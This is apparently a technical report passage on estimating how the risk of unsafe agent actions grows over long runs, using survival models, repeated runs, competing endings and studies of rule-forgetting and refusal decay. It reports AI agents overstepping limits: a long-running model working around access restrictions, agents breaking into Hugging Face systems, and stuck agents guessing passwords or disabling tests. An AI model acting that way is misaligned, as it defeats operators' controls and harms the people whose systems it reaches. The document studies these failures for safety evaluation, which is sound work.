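METR's tasks differ a lot in difficulty even when humans need the same time for them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a model that gives each task its own difficulty. In that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random. Some of this spread is probably error in the recorded human times, especially the estimated ones. The real differences in difficulty could still be large enough for mixing easy and hard tasks to produce a falling hazard in the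 pooled data.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging exp(−λt) over tasks gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1. An analyst who fitted it and took it to describe a single task would report a falling hazard, even though the hazard does not fall within any task.

Ruiqi Zhao generalises this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). In Zhao's model, each task has a frailty Z, with the same distribution at every task length, and the cumulative hazard within a task is Z × (t/s)ᵏ. Zhao proves that a log-logistic success curve with steepness β can come from any within-task shape k that is at least β, but not from a smaller k. The same holds for a fitted Weibull shape. Mixing tasks can lower the pooled shape but never raise it, so the pooled curve gives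 a lower bound on k but no upper bound. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore compatible with a within-task shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task, Zhao obtained a fitted Weibull shape of 0.53, lower than most of the values that had persuaded Ord.

On a log-logistic curve, β is 1 or less if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and a constant hazard within tasks then remains possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes are almost exactly at this boundary. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would still not put an upper limit on k, because each task contributes only one outcome at one length.

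### Two runs of the same task

Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent's failures come from chance or from differences between tasks. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it might have a 50 percent chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. The single-run success rate is the same in both cases, but the chance that two runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed is 25 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

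Zhao turns this agreement between runs into an estimate of k. A task with frailty Z and length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z × H₀(t)), where H₀(t) = (t/s)ᵏ. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability, exp(−2Z × H₀(t)), so a second run doubles the cumulative hazard. Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles it, since

2 × (t/s)ᵏ = (2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ.

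Averaging over tasks then gives

Pr(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

On a log₂ time scale, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on one-hour tasks is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the later part adds more risk than the earlier part, so adding less than an hour to the task has the same effect as a second run.

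For a curve with β = 0.8, the results at the 50 percent horizon would be:

| Within-task shape k | Lengthening equivalent to a second run | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | × 2 | 36% |
| 2 | × 1.4 | 43% |

All three shapes produce the same single-run curve. When runs of the same task agree more often, differences between tasks account for more of the pooled decline, and the hazard within a task must rise more steeply to produce the observed curve.

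The averaging step relies on frailty having the same distribution at length t and at the longer length. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, that extra difficulty accounts for part of the apparent rise in hazard. The direction of the hazard does not depend on the Weibull form, however. Zhao proves that, for any curve, the shift is at least 1 everywhere if the average hazard within tasks never rises.

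### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a system's METR runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

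Zhao's own reanalysis covers two public releases of METR's data, with 170 tasks in the older and 228 in the newer. It estimates 1/k for each AI model with at least 60 repeated tasks. If the hazard clearly fell, the 95 percent interval for 1/k would lie entirely above 1, but no interval did in the main analyses. This alone doesn't rule out a falling hazard. The results for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, are stronger evidence against one. For GPT-5 in the newer release, the single-run curve has a β of about 0.8, which could be read as a falling hazard. But the repeated runs give a k of about 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8, which means the hazard rises.

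The finding is much weaker under some choices of data than others:

| Data used | Frontier models with k clearly above 1, older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of 8 minutes or more | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row reports a check for runs that agree for an irrelevant reason. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault spoils them all, their agreement looks like frailty and raises the estimate of k. Zhao found no clear sign of such correlation, but the test would often miss a moderate amount. The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. Zhao suggests that it may come from errors in human times or from a mix of tasks that varies with length, but has not established either.

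Zhao's estimator also assumes that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun based on how the runs turned out. It needs the single-run curve to be log-logistic, but Nguyen and Fithian get better predictions from a curve that is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes. Leaving out the tasks under 8 minutes removes part of that flat stretch and barely changes the counts, which is somewhat reassuring.

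k describes how the hazard changes within a task only if the prefix assumption holds, which here means that the first ten minutes of a two-hour task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao's experiments on a simpler task found that this assumption can fail. If it does, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. The evidence therefore undermines the claim that agents' hazards fall within a task, but gives weaker support to the claim that they rise. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper that Zhao cites, independently corrected METR's curves for frailty and also found shape parameters above 1, but it relies on a similar assumption about task length.

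### Repeating scenarios in a safety test

Testers can look for the same agreement between runs in records of unsafe actions. Suppose they build the 1,000 one-hour episodes by running each of 100 scenarios 10 times, find 10 unsafe runs, and count the pairs of unsafe runs that share a scenario. They would expect about 0.4 such pairs if every scenario carried the same 1 percent risk, and about 4 if a tenth of the scenarios carried all the risk. Several shared pairs would therefore be good evidence that the scenarios carry a mixture of risks. In that case, if the hazard within each scenario is constant, the 63 percent forecast is probably too high for a long run of one scenario.

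The pairs would not show how much too high the estimate is. A gamma frailty with variance 9 also gives about 4 pairs, but its 100-hour risk is 23 percent, compared with 10 percent under the two-group mixture. The expected number of groups of three unsafe runs in one scenario is 1.8 under the gamma distribution and 1.0 under the mixture, but 1,000 episodes are far too few to tell those apart. The pairs also cannot show whether the hazard rises within a scenario, and neither can any other pass-or-fail record from episodes of a single length.

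## Does a long run begin like a short test?

Comparing episodes of different lengths can show whether the hazard rises within a scenario only if the opening part of a long run behaves like a short test of the same length. This is called the prefix assumption. Suppose two-hour episodes are unsafe four times as often as one-hour episodes. If the assumption holds, the second hour is more dangerous than the first. If it doesn't, the first hour of a two-hour episode may already be riskier than a one-hour test.

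All the forecasts so far have relied on this assumption. To see where it enters, let H(t | T) be the cumulative hazard up to time t in a run meant to last T hours. One-hour tests measure H(1 | 1), whereas the operator needs H(100 | 100), which is a product of three factors:

H(100 | 100) = H(1 | 1) × [H(1 | 100) / H(1 | 1)] × [H(100 | 100) / H(1 | 100)].

The last factor is the growth of the cumulative hazard within the long run, and the constant, Weibull and piecewise models are all attempts to supply it. The middle factor compares the first hour of the long run with a one-hour test, and all three models set it to 1. (Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* derives the same split in logarithms.)

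In the running example, a middle factor of 2 raises the constant-hazard forecast from 63 to 86 percent, and a factor of 0.5 lowers it to 39 percent. The upper bound that applies when the average hazard never rises changes in the same way.

The first hour of a run can depend on how long the run will last, because a long assignment can differ from a short one from the start. An agent asked to migrate 200 files gets a longer prompt than one asked to migrate two, probably has more tools and permissions, and may plan its work differently. It may also know how many steps it has.

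### What pass-or-fail totals can't reveal

Suppose testers run 1,000 one-hour episodes and 1,000 two-hour episodes of the same kind of task, and find 10 unsafe episodes at the shorter length and 40 at the longer. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Unsafe in the one-hour episodes | Unsafe in hour 1 of the two-hour episodes | Unsafe in hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rises during the run | 10 | 10 | 30 |
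| Longer tasks are riskier throughout | 10 | 20 | 20 |

A Weibull curve fitted to the totals has a shape parameter of 2 in both cases and predicts a 63 percent risk for a 10-hour run. But if longer tasks are riskier throughout, and their hazard stays at 0.02 per hour regardless of length, the risk is only 18 percent.

Zhao proves that no analysis of the totals can separate such explanations. For each task length, the totals give only the chance of completing the whole task without a failure. As long as that chance falls as tasks get longer, a single survival curve fits the totals at every length. A model in which every short task is exactly the start of a longer one then reproduces the data perfectly, even if it is wrong about the opening steps. More data or a better estimator doesn't help. The repeated-run estimate of k has the same limitation because it also uses only the final outcome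 of each run.

Overall success rates can sometimes refute the prefix assumption. Under that assumption, a run cannot succeed at 48 steps without first succeeding at 24, so a higher success rate on longer tasks would contradict it. Repeating each task can expose contradictions that the averages miss. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the 24-step tasks and never on the rest, but has a 50 percent chance on every 48-step task. The average success rate is the same at both lengths, but if the 24-step tasks were the openings of the 48-step ones, the agent would never succeed on half of the longer tasks. If the assumption fails only because early steps are harder in longer tasks, the results usually will not contradict it.

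Testers can avoid this problem by recording whether each run is still free of failure at a fixed checkpoint. In the example, they would count the unsafe actions in hour 1 of the two-hour episodes to see whether there were 10 or 20. In Zhao's most sensitive design, testers run the same instance several times at each of two lengths. If the prefix assumption holds and the runs are independent, the difference between the two lengths is as likely to be positive as negative for any instance. Testers can therefore flip the signs at random to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. They can also randomly assign different instances to each length, but opposite effects on different instances might then cancel out.

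Testers can check this for agents without finishing the long runs. They can set up a 100-hour task and stop it after one hour, as long as the agent has no sign that they will. A thousand such starts take 1,000 hours instead of 100,000. But unsafe actions are rare, so the comparison needs many episodes. A count of 20 against 10 is only just significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the one-hour risk, testers would need about 2,000 short tests and 2,000 long-run starts. To detect a 50 percent increase, they would need about 6,000 of each.

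### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments with language models that reason before answering. The task was a chain of small sums. The prompt gave a starting value x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and the model had to output

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for every step k. All values stayed between 0 and 9, and a program could check each one. A 24-step task used exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same starting value and coefficients, so any difference on those steps came from the way the longer task was posed.

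Each experiment used 100 new instances and ran each of them eight times at each length. In the pilot, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. It did worse in the longer task on 65 instances, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The other experiments found the same effect:

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in runs with the shared steps right (95% interval) |
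|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, pilot's sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

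In the pilot, the cumulative hazard of a first error over the shared steps was about 0.14 in the short task and 0.33 in the long one, with a middle value of 2.4 for the ratio between them. The same ratio would raise the 100-hour forecast in the running example from 63 to 91 percent. This only illustrates the scale, because the pilot measured harmless arithmetic errors rather than unsafe actions.

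With the recommended settings, most of Qwen3-8B's drop came near the end of the shorter task. The two lengths differed by only 2 points over the first 18 steps. But on steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were still correct was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued. A piecewise forecast that extended the shorter task's last failure rate would have started about seven times too low for the longer task. gpt-oss-20b also showed a difference well before the end, with failure rates on steps 25 to 30 of 1.6 percent in the shorter task and 7.2 percent in the longer one.

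### Longer inputs

In a third experiment, Zhao changed the length of the lists and the number of values requested separately to find the cause of the 9.5-point drop. In one version, for example, the prompt contained lists of 48 coefficients but asked for only the first 24 values, with an extra sentence to make that clear. The drop splits into 11.5 points from the longer lists and 1.3 points from asking for more values, minus a gain of 3.3 points associated with the extra sentence. Only the effect of the lists was clearly different from zero.

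The longer lists added 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than studies of long contexts usually add. They also led the model to generate 1.42 times as many tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding an entry in a longer list was harder or the longer reasoning introduced errors.

Longer lists explained 16.9 points of the drop for gpt-oss-20b, about half of it. Asking for more values, which also removed the extra sentence, explained another 11.4 points. Some of the total drop came from runs without a readable answer (69 of 800 at length 96). Counting all of those as correct on the shared steps would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

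When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent, about the level of a short task. An operator might get a similar benefit by splitting a long job into separate short ones, but would need a way to verify each intermediate result before using it in the next job.

The violation also distorted estimates of the shape parameter, k. In one comparison, a method that used only final outcomes gave a k of 7.45, while the same method applied to the errors within long runs gave 4.20. The estimate from final outcomes was higher in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B. Zhao doesn't treat the size of the gap as reliable, but its direction is what one would expect if early steps are harder in longer tasks.

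These experiments show that the prefix assumption doesn't always hold. They don't provide a correction for agents, because the tasks involved no tools, environment or opportunity for an unsafe action. Longer agent tasks may or may not start with longer inputs, so testers would have to check this for each deployment.

### A rule given many messages earlier

Safety experiments have mostly varied the history before a short task, rather than the length of the task. They are closer to tests of a late moment in a long run, when the hazard may have changed since the start. They are also relevant to the start of a run if the deployed agent begins with an old conversation in its context and the test agent does not.

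The clearest of these experiments is by Shen and colleagues, who call it GHOST when an agent overlooks a safety rule from earlier in a conversation. They built 103 scenarios in which the user asks for a task with a rule attached, such as deleting a data file but backing it up first. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task. The history between the two requests is either short or long, and the second request either repeats the rule or omits it, which gives four conditions. The original rule remains in the agent's context in all of them.

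The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation on subjects such as Kyoto's literature and Bauhaus architecture. The agent then had at most five turns of its own to finish the task. Shen and colleagues ran every scenario five times in each condition and counted unsafe completions, in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
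|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule, but neither condition alone made a difference. Most of the other models show a similar pattern. The main exception is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often broke the rule after a long history even when the user had just repeated it. Shen and colleagues therefore say that a growing context may raise the hazard, not that it causes failure in all conditions.

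A history of 6,000 tokens is short for current agents, and a one-hour test could easily contain one. But such a test may lack the sequence of events in which the agent receives a rule, does unrelated work and then returns to the original task. Testers could include that sequence in a short episode. If they leave it out, their tests measure something like the 1 percent rate, while a long deployment run may repeatedly produce the situation with the 12 percent rate.

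Compounding 12.4 percent over every such return would be wrong, though. Shen and colleagues report that in 11.5 percent of matched pairs, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the rule repeated and unsafely without it. If all 515 pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 9 to 14 percent. The reported interval, which allows for repeated runs of the same scenario, is 6.4 to 17.1 percent. The extra width suggests the same scenarios tended to go wrong each time, as they would if the risk of failure differed widely between scenarios.

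The increase is also reversible. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores safety rules as the user states them, adds the relevant ones to each later request and checks actions before they run. GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions with this system. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules without checking actions cut unsafe completions from 31.1 to 4.3 percent. Such a system would change an operator's hazard curve, so testers should use the same system that the operator will.

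### Rules that fade and rules that disappear

In the GHOST experiment, agents overlooked a rule that was still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how this changes as a conversation goes on. Models read a policy with eight formatting rules, then worked through a scripted software-debugging session. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At one of six points between turns 5 and 25, the script asked for a long report that gave the model a reason to break the prohibitions.

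With descriptions of 20 extra tools in its context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for required text would have missed the violations. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, broke almost no rules at any turn.

Gamage found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. This is another reason to log several measures of run length. It also suggests one way the prefix assumption could fail. A deployed agent may well have more tools than a test agent, and in Gamage's experiment the extra tool descriptions had raised the average context from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens by turn 5. In the two models also given neutral tool descriptions of similar length, Gamage attributes 62 to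 100 percent of the effect to the content of the original descriptions.

Gamage tests formatting rules in place of safety rules and leaves open whether compliance with a safety rule, such as a ban on disclosing passwords, declines at the same rate. The percentages also include sessions in which the model had already broken the rule, so they don't measure the risk of a first violation (the hazard).

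Compaction can also remove a rule from the context. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests five models with three versions of the context, on tasks in which an agent can exceed its authorisation. Agents never did so with the full context or with a summary that kept the rules, but they did so in 87 percent of runs with a summary that left the rules out. The experiment used four domains chosen because they produced many failures, so 87 percent is not a typical rate. The two zero rates are more informative, because they suggest that shortening the context is harmless if the rules survive. The inbox experiment described earlier gives weaker support for this, because repeating the instruction did not stop every deletion.

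An agent's context can contain bad examples as well as old rules. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximising profit for a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often continued the drift. In a long run, an agent's own mistakes can create such a record, whereas a short test usually starts without one. Two runs of equal length could therefore have quite different hazards, depending on what happened earlier in each.

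### Refusals that rise and fall

Length does not always make an agent more dangerous. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark that required several tool calls, and inserted up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated material. With random tokens placed after the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent, though the paper's abstract gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10 percent and the results give it as half the original rate. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

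The risk depends not only on how often an agent refuses but also on whether it can carry out the harmful task, and that ability declined too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent at 200,000 tokens, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that refuses less often but can no longer use its tools may do less harm than before. GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate is not clear evidence of caution, since Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals.

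Performance also declined more slowly when the padding came before the request than when it came after. A long autonomous run is more like the second case, because the request usually comes first and the agent's own work follows it. However, that work consists of code, tool results and reasoning, which are more relevant to the task than random tokens. The models date from 2025 and the tasks were the easiest in the benchmark, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But it still holds that a longer context can raise or lower the hazard, and that the direction can differ between models.

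### A long-running model in internal use

Evidence from real use is rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI described a general-purpose model it had designed to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took actions that users had not authorised, including working around technical restrictions on what it could reach. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

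This shows that a set of evaluations can miss serious failures, but it doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong. The hazard might have risen during long runs, or it might have been constant and low, with long runs leaving more time for a failure to occur. The model was also different. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In one incident it found a way through after about an hour of attempts, so an evaluation with a shorter time limit would have ended before then and recorded no failure.

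OpenAI then built evaluations from the incidents and wrote that an evaluation should match the kinds and lengths of runs that occur in deployment. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it stayed aligned for longer. That fits the GHOST results, in which agents broke rules when the user didn't repeat them, though they had followed the same rules when the user did.

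Before restoring limited access, OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it, and gave users more control. It reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since then. Because OpenAI introduced these measures together, it is unclear from that record how much the memory training contributed. The account gives no counts of runs, hours or incidents, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a hazard for the period before or after the changes.

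### Why none of this gives a shape parameter

Together, these studies are good evidence that length can matter, but they don't provide a value of k for unsafe actions in deployment. The GHOST study comes close in that it measures real rule-breaking by agents at two history lengths. But many different curves fit two points, and the study has no data beyond 6,000 tokens. The rate of rule-breaking also depends on whether the user repeats the rule, which a Weibull curve can't represent.

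*ForesightSafety-SAGE* ran the same scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns, for 360 episodes in total, and found unsafe behaviour in 43.3 percent of episodes with the 4-turn limit and 49.4 percent of those with the 10-turn limit. Putting these rates into the Weibull formula gives a k of about 0.2, which means the hazard falls steeply. For scenarios designed to become unstable over time, the rates were 62.9 and 80.0 percent, which give a k of about 0.5.

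Neither value would be safe to use. An adaptive attacker was trying to provoke the agent, so the results reflect the attacker's timing as well as the agent's. Some episodes ended before the limit, and the scenarios differ in risk, which lowers the apparent shape. The overall difference is only 11 unsafe episodes out of 180, and because the rates cover whole episodes, they don't show whether the first four turns were the same under both limits.

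*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of more than 2,500 agent interactions averaging 14.7 turns, reports that failures can appear after several safe steps. Such late failures aren't enough to establish a rising hazard either, because a constant hazard would also produce them. To estimate how the hazard changes during a run, testers would need the times of first unsafe actions and the exposure at each stage, from long runs under conditions close to deployment.

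Until such data exist, a forecaster can at least include the middle factor in the uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster is 95 percent confident that the first hour of the long run is between half and twice as risky as the tests. This doubt about the prefix assumption matters most if the forecaster believes they already know the shape, k. If k is fixed at 1, the uncertainty in H(100) grows from a factor of 1.86 in each direction to 2.5, and the interval for the 100-hour risk widens from 42–84 percent to about 33–92 percent. If k has to be estimated from the 10 unsafe actions in the running example, the factor grows only from 18.6 to about 20.

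## Runs that finish, stop or reach a limit first

The forecasts so far assume that a run continues until the agent acts unsafely or the planned time is up. Many runs end sooner, because the agent completes the task, gives up and reports a problem, or triggers a monitor that halts the run. The agent can't act unsafely after its run has ended, so a forecast that leaves out these early endings overstates the risk of a single run.

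Statisticians call these endings competing risks and separate them from censoring. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) uses data from a trial of diabetes patients on dialysis. Among the 636 patients who took a placebo, 243 had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiac death, 129 died of other causes first, and 264 had none of these events before observation ended. Those 264 are censored because they could still have a heart attack later, unlike the 129 who had died of other causes.

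An agent's run is censored if it would have continued without the testers' time limit, as when the agent is still working after an hour. A run that finishes after 40 minutes is not censored, because it has no second hour to observe. A halt by a monitor counts as a competing ending if the same monitor will operate in deployment. If it won't, the halted runs would have continued there, probably with a higher hazard than the other runs.

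*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that treating other endings as censored gives the risk in an ideal world where those endings don't exist. Testers who treat finished runs this way are therefore not estimating the risk in actual runs. Even the ideal-world interpretation holds only if the endings are independent of one another, and according to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, this can't be tested from the data.

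### The risk within a limit on attempts

Bouke puts the competing endings into a model that counts attempts instead of hours. At each attempt, a run that is still going can end in four ways:

- The agent takes an unsafe action that succeeds, with probability e.
- The agent completes the task, with probability s.
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or asking a human for help, with probability g.
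- A monitor halts the run, with probability d.

Otherwise the run continues, up to a limit of K attempts. The hazard of ending for any reason is h = e + s + g + d. For an unsafe action to end the run at attempt t, the run must first get through t − 1 attempts without any ending, which has probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ if the hazards are constant. Adding up the attempts gives

risk by limit K = e + e(1 − h) + … + e(1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹ = (e/h)(1 − (1 − h)ᴷ).

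As K grows, the risk approaches e/h but never exceeds it. The total hazard h determines how soon runs end, and e/h is the share of them that end unsafely.

In Bouke's example, K is 10 and the agent is as likely to succeed as to act unsafely on each attempt. The risk is 0.092 if both probabilities are 0.01 and 0.446 if both are 0.10. The ceiling is 50 percent in both cases, but 82 percent of runs are still going after 10 attempts at the lower probabilities, compared with 11 percent at the higher ones.

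To apply this to the running example, count each hour as one attempt and suppose the environment blocks nothing, so that e is 0.01. The long-run risk then depends heavily on how often runs end in other ways:

| Hazard of all other endings | Ceiling e/h | Risk in 1 attempt | Risk in 10 attempts | Risk in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% | 9% | 43% |
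| 0.04 | 20% | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 1% | 7% | 10% |

An operator should be cautious about claiming the lower figures. Test tasks finish within an hour because testers chose short ones, but a 100-hour job has almost no chance of finishing in its first hour, so the completion rate on short tasks is a poor guide to the rate on long ones. The lower figures also apply to only one run. If the operator gives the agent a new task whenever it finishes one, the risk over 100 hours of work is again 63 percent.

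A new model can have a lower unsafe hazard than an old one and still be riskier in long runs. Suppose the old model has an unsafe hazard of 0.01 and a hazard of 0.04 for all other endings, while for the new model both hazards are 0.008. In one attempt, the new model's risk is slightly lower, at 0.8 percent against 1 percent. Over 100 attempts, its risk is 40 percent, twice the old model's, because its runs are less likely to end in another way first. Allignol and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where a treatment that lowers both hazards, but lowers the competing one more, may eventually increase the event that doctors want to prevent.

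### The largest safe limit, and tasks with no safe solution

An operator who will tolerate a risk of at most ε can solve the formula for K. If ε is at or above the ceiling e/h, no limit is necessary. Otherwise (1 − h)ᴷ must be at least 1 − εh/e, so the largest acceptable limit is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With an unsafe hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.04, a tolerance of 15 percent allows 27 attempts, and a tolerance of 20 percent allows any number.

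If the agent cannot complete the task within the rules, s is zero. Unless something else ends the run, the same tolerances then allow only 16 and 22 attempts, and without a limit on attempts the agent is certain to take an unsafe action eventually. Stopping safely limits this risk in the same way as completing the task. If the agent gives up with probability 0.04 per attempt, its chance of taking an unsafe action is at most 20 percent, whether or not the task is possible.

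Impossible tasks also make up a growing share of the runs still going. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, agents never give up, and the other rates are as above, then 47 percent of the runs still going after 50 attempts are on impossible tasks, because most of the others have finished. If agents act unsafely more often when they are stuck, the pooled hazard can rise during the run, whereas it declines when runs in risky scenarios drop out early.

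Some evidence suggests that being stuck has this effect. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation set up an improvised message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models had concluded that some tasks were impossible, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The ratio is per task, not per attempt, so part of it may reflect the extra time agents spent on tasks they couldn't solve.

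Making it easier for agents to stop seems to reduce unsafe requests and runs that reach a limit. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models coding tasks with an 80-step limit and faults such as a read-only source folder. In half of the runs, agents had a tool for asking a human for help and instructions on when to use it. When only outside help could fix the fault, the tool and instructions reduced the share of runs that ended at a limit from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Some agents made an unsafe request, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, after they had enough evidence that they were stuck. The share of runs in which this happened fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent.

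Shorter runs probably explain only part of that drop. Once agents had enough evidence to stop, they made an average of 38.9 more tool calls without the help tool and 17.5 with it. Dividing the shares of unsafe runs by these averages gives roughly 1.0 and 0.4 unsafe runs per thousand calls, so the rate per call seems to have fallen too, unless unsafe requests came mostly late in the longer runs. However, in ten runs with the tool, agents asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and all ten failed the task.

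In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could fully complete only by breaking a rule. In the persistent condition, agents had instructions to keep going until the task was done, and the software sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped. Violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. In half of the pairs where only the persistent run had a violation, it occurred before the software had sent the agent back at all. The opening instructions may have made agents more willing to break a rule (a higher e) or just slower to stop (a lower g), and the overall violation rates can't separate the two.

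### Attempts and what the environment allows

The unsafe hazard e is again a × b, the rate of out-of-scope attempts times the chance that one succeeds in the environment. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so the agent can try again. Suppose a is 0.05 per attempt and the hazards of the other endings add up to 0.045. In a sandbox that blocks nine out of ten out-of-scope attempts, e is 0.005 and the risk within 100 attempts is 10 percent. In a deployment that blocks none, e is 0.05 and the risk is 53 percent.

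A deployment may well block less than a sandbox, because an agent often needs real credentials and network access to do its job. Testers can also be wrong about what their own sandbox blocks. Anthropic reports tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, 20 had an effect outside the approved scope, and 19 involved open network access from an environment meant to be isolated. These counts aren't enough to estimate b, because the reports omit the number of attempts the environment blocked.

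Estimating b requires counting attempts and effects in the same runs. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested Llama 3.1, an older model, on money transfers with a fixed limit. In one set of scenarios, the model attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 percent of cases when such transfers were blocked, and completed one in 41 percent when they were allowed. Because the two figures come from different settings, their ratio is not b, though Bouke treats them as coming from the same runs, which would suggest a b of one half. In another evaluation that Bouke cites, which is more useful for estimating b, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and 3 succeeded.

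The environment can also block a safe stop. Bouke describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Its observed rate of safe stopping was zero, even though it was clearly disposed to stop.

### When the agent knows its limit

A test with a limit of K attempts gives a valid estimate of the risk at that limit, even if the agent knows the limit. But Bouke warns that the estimate doesn't transfer to another limit if the agent's behaviour depends on how many attempts it has left.

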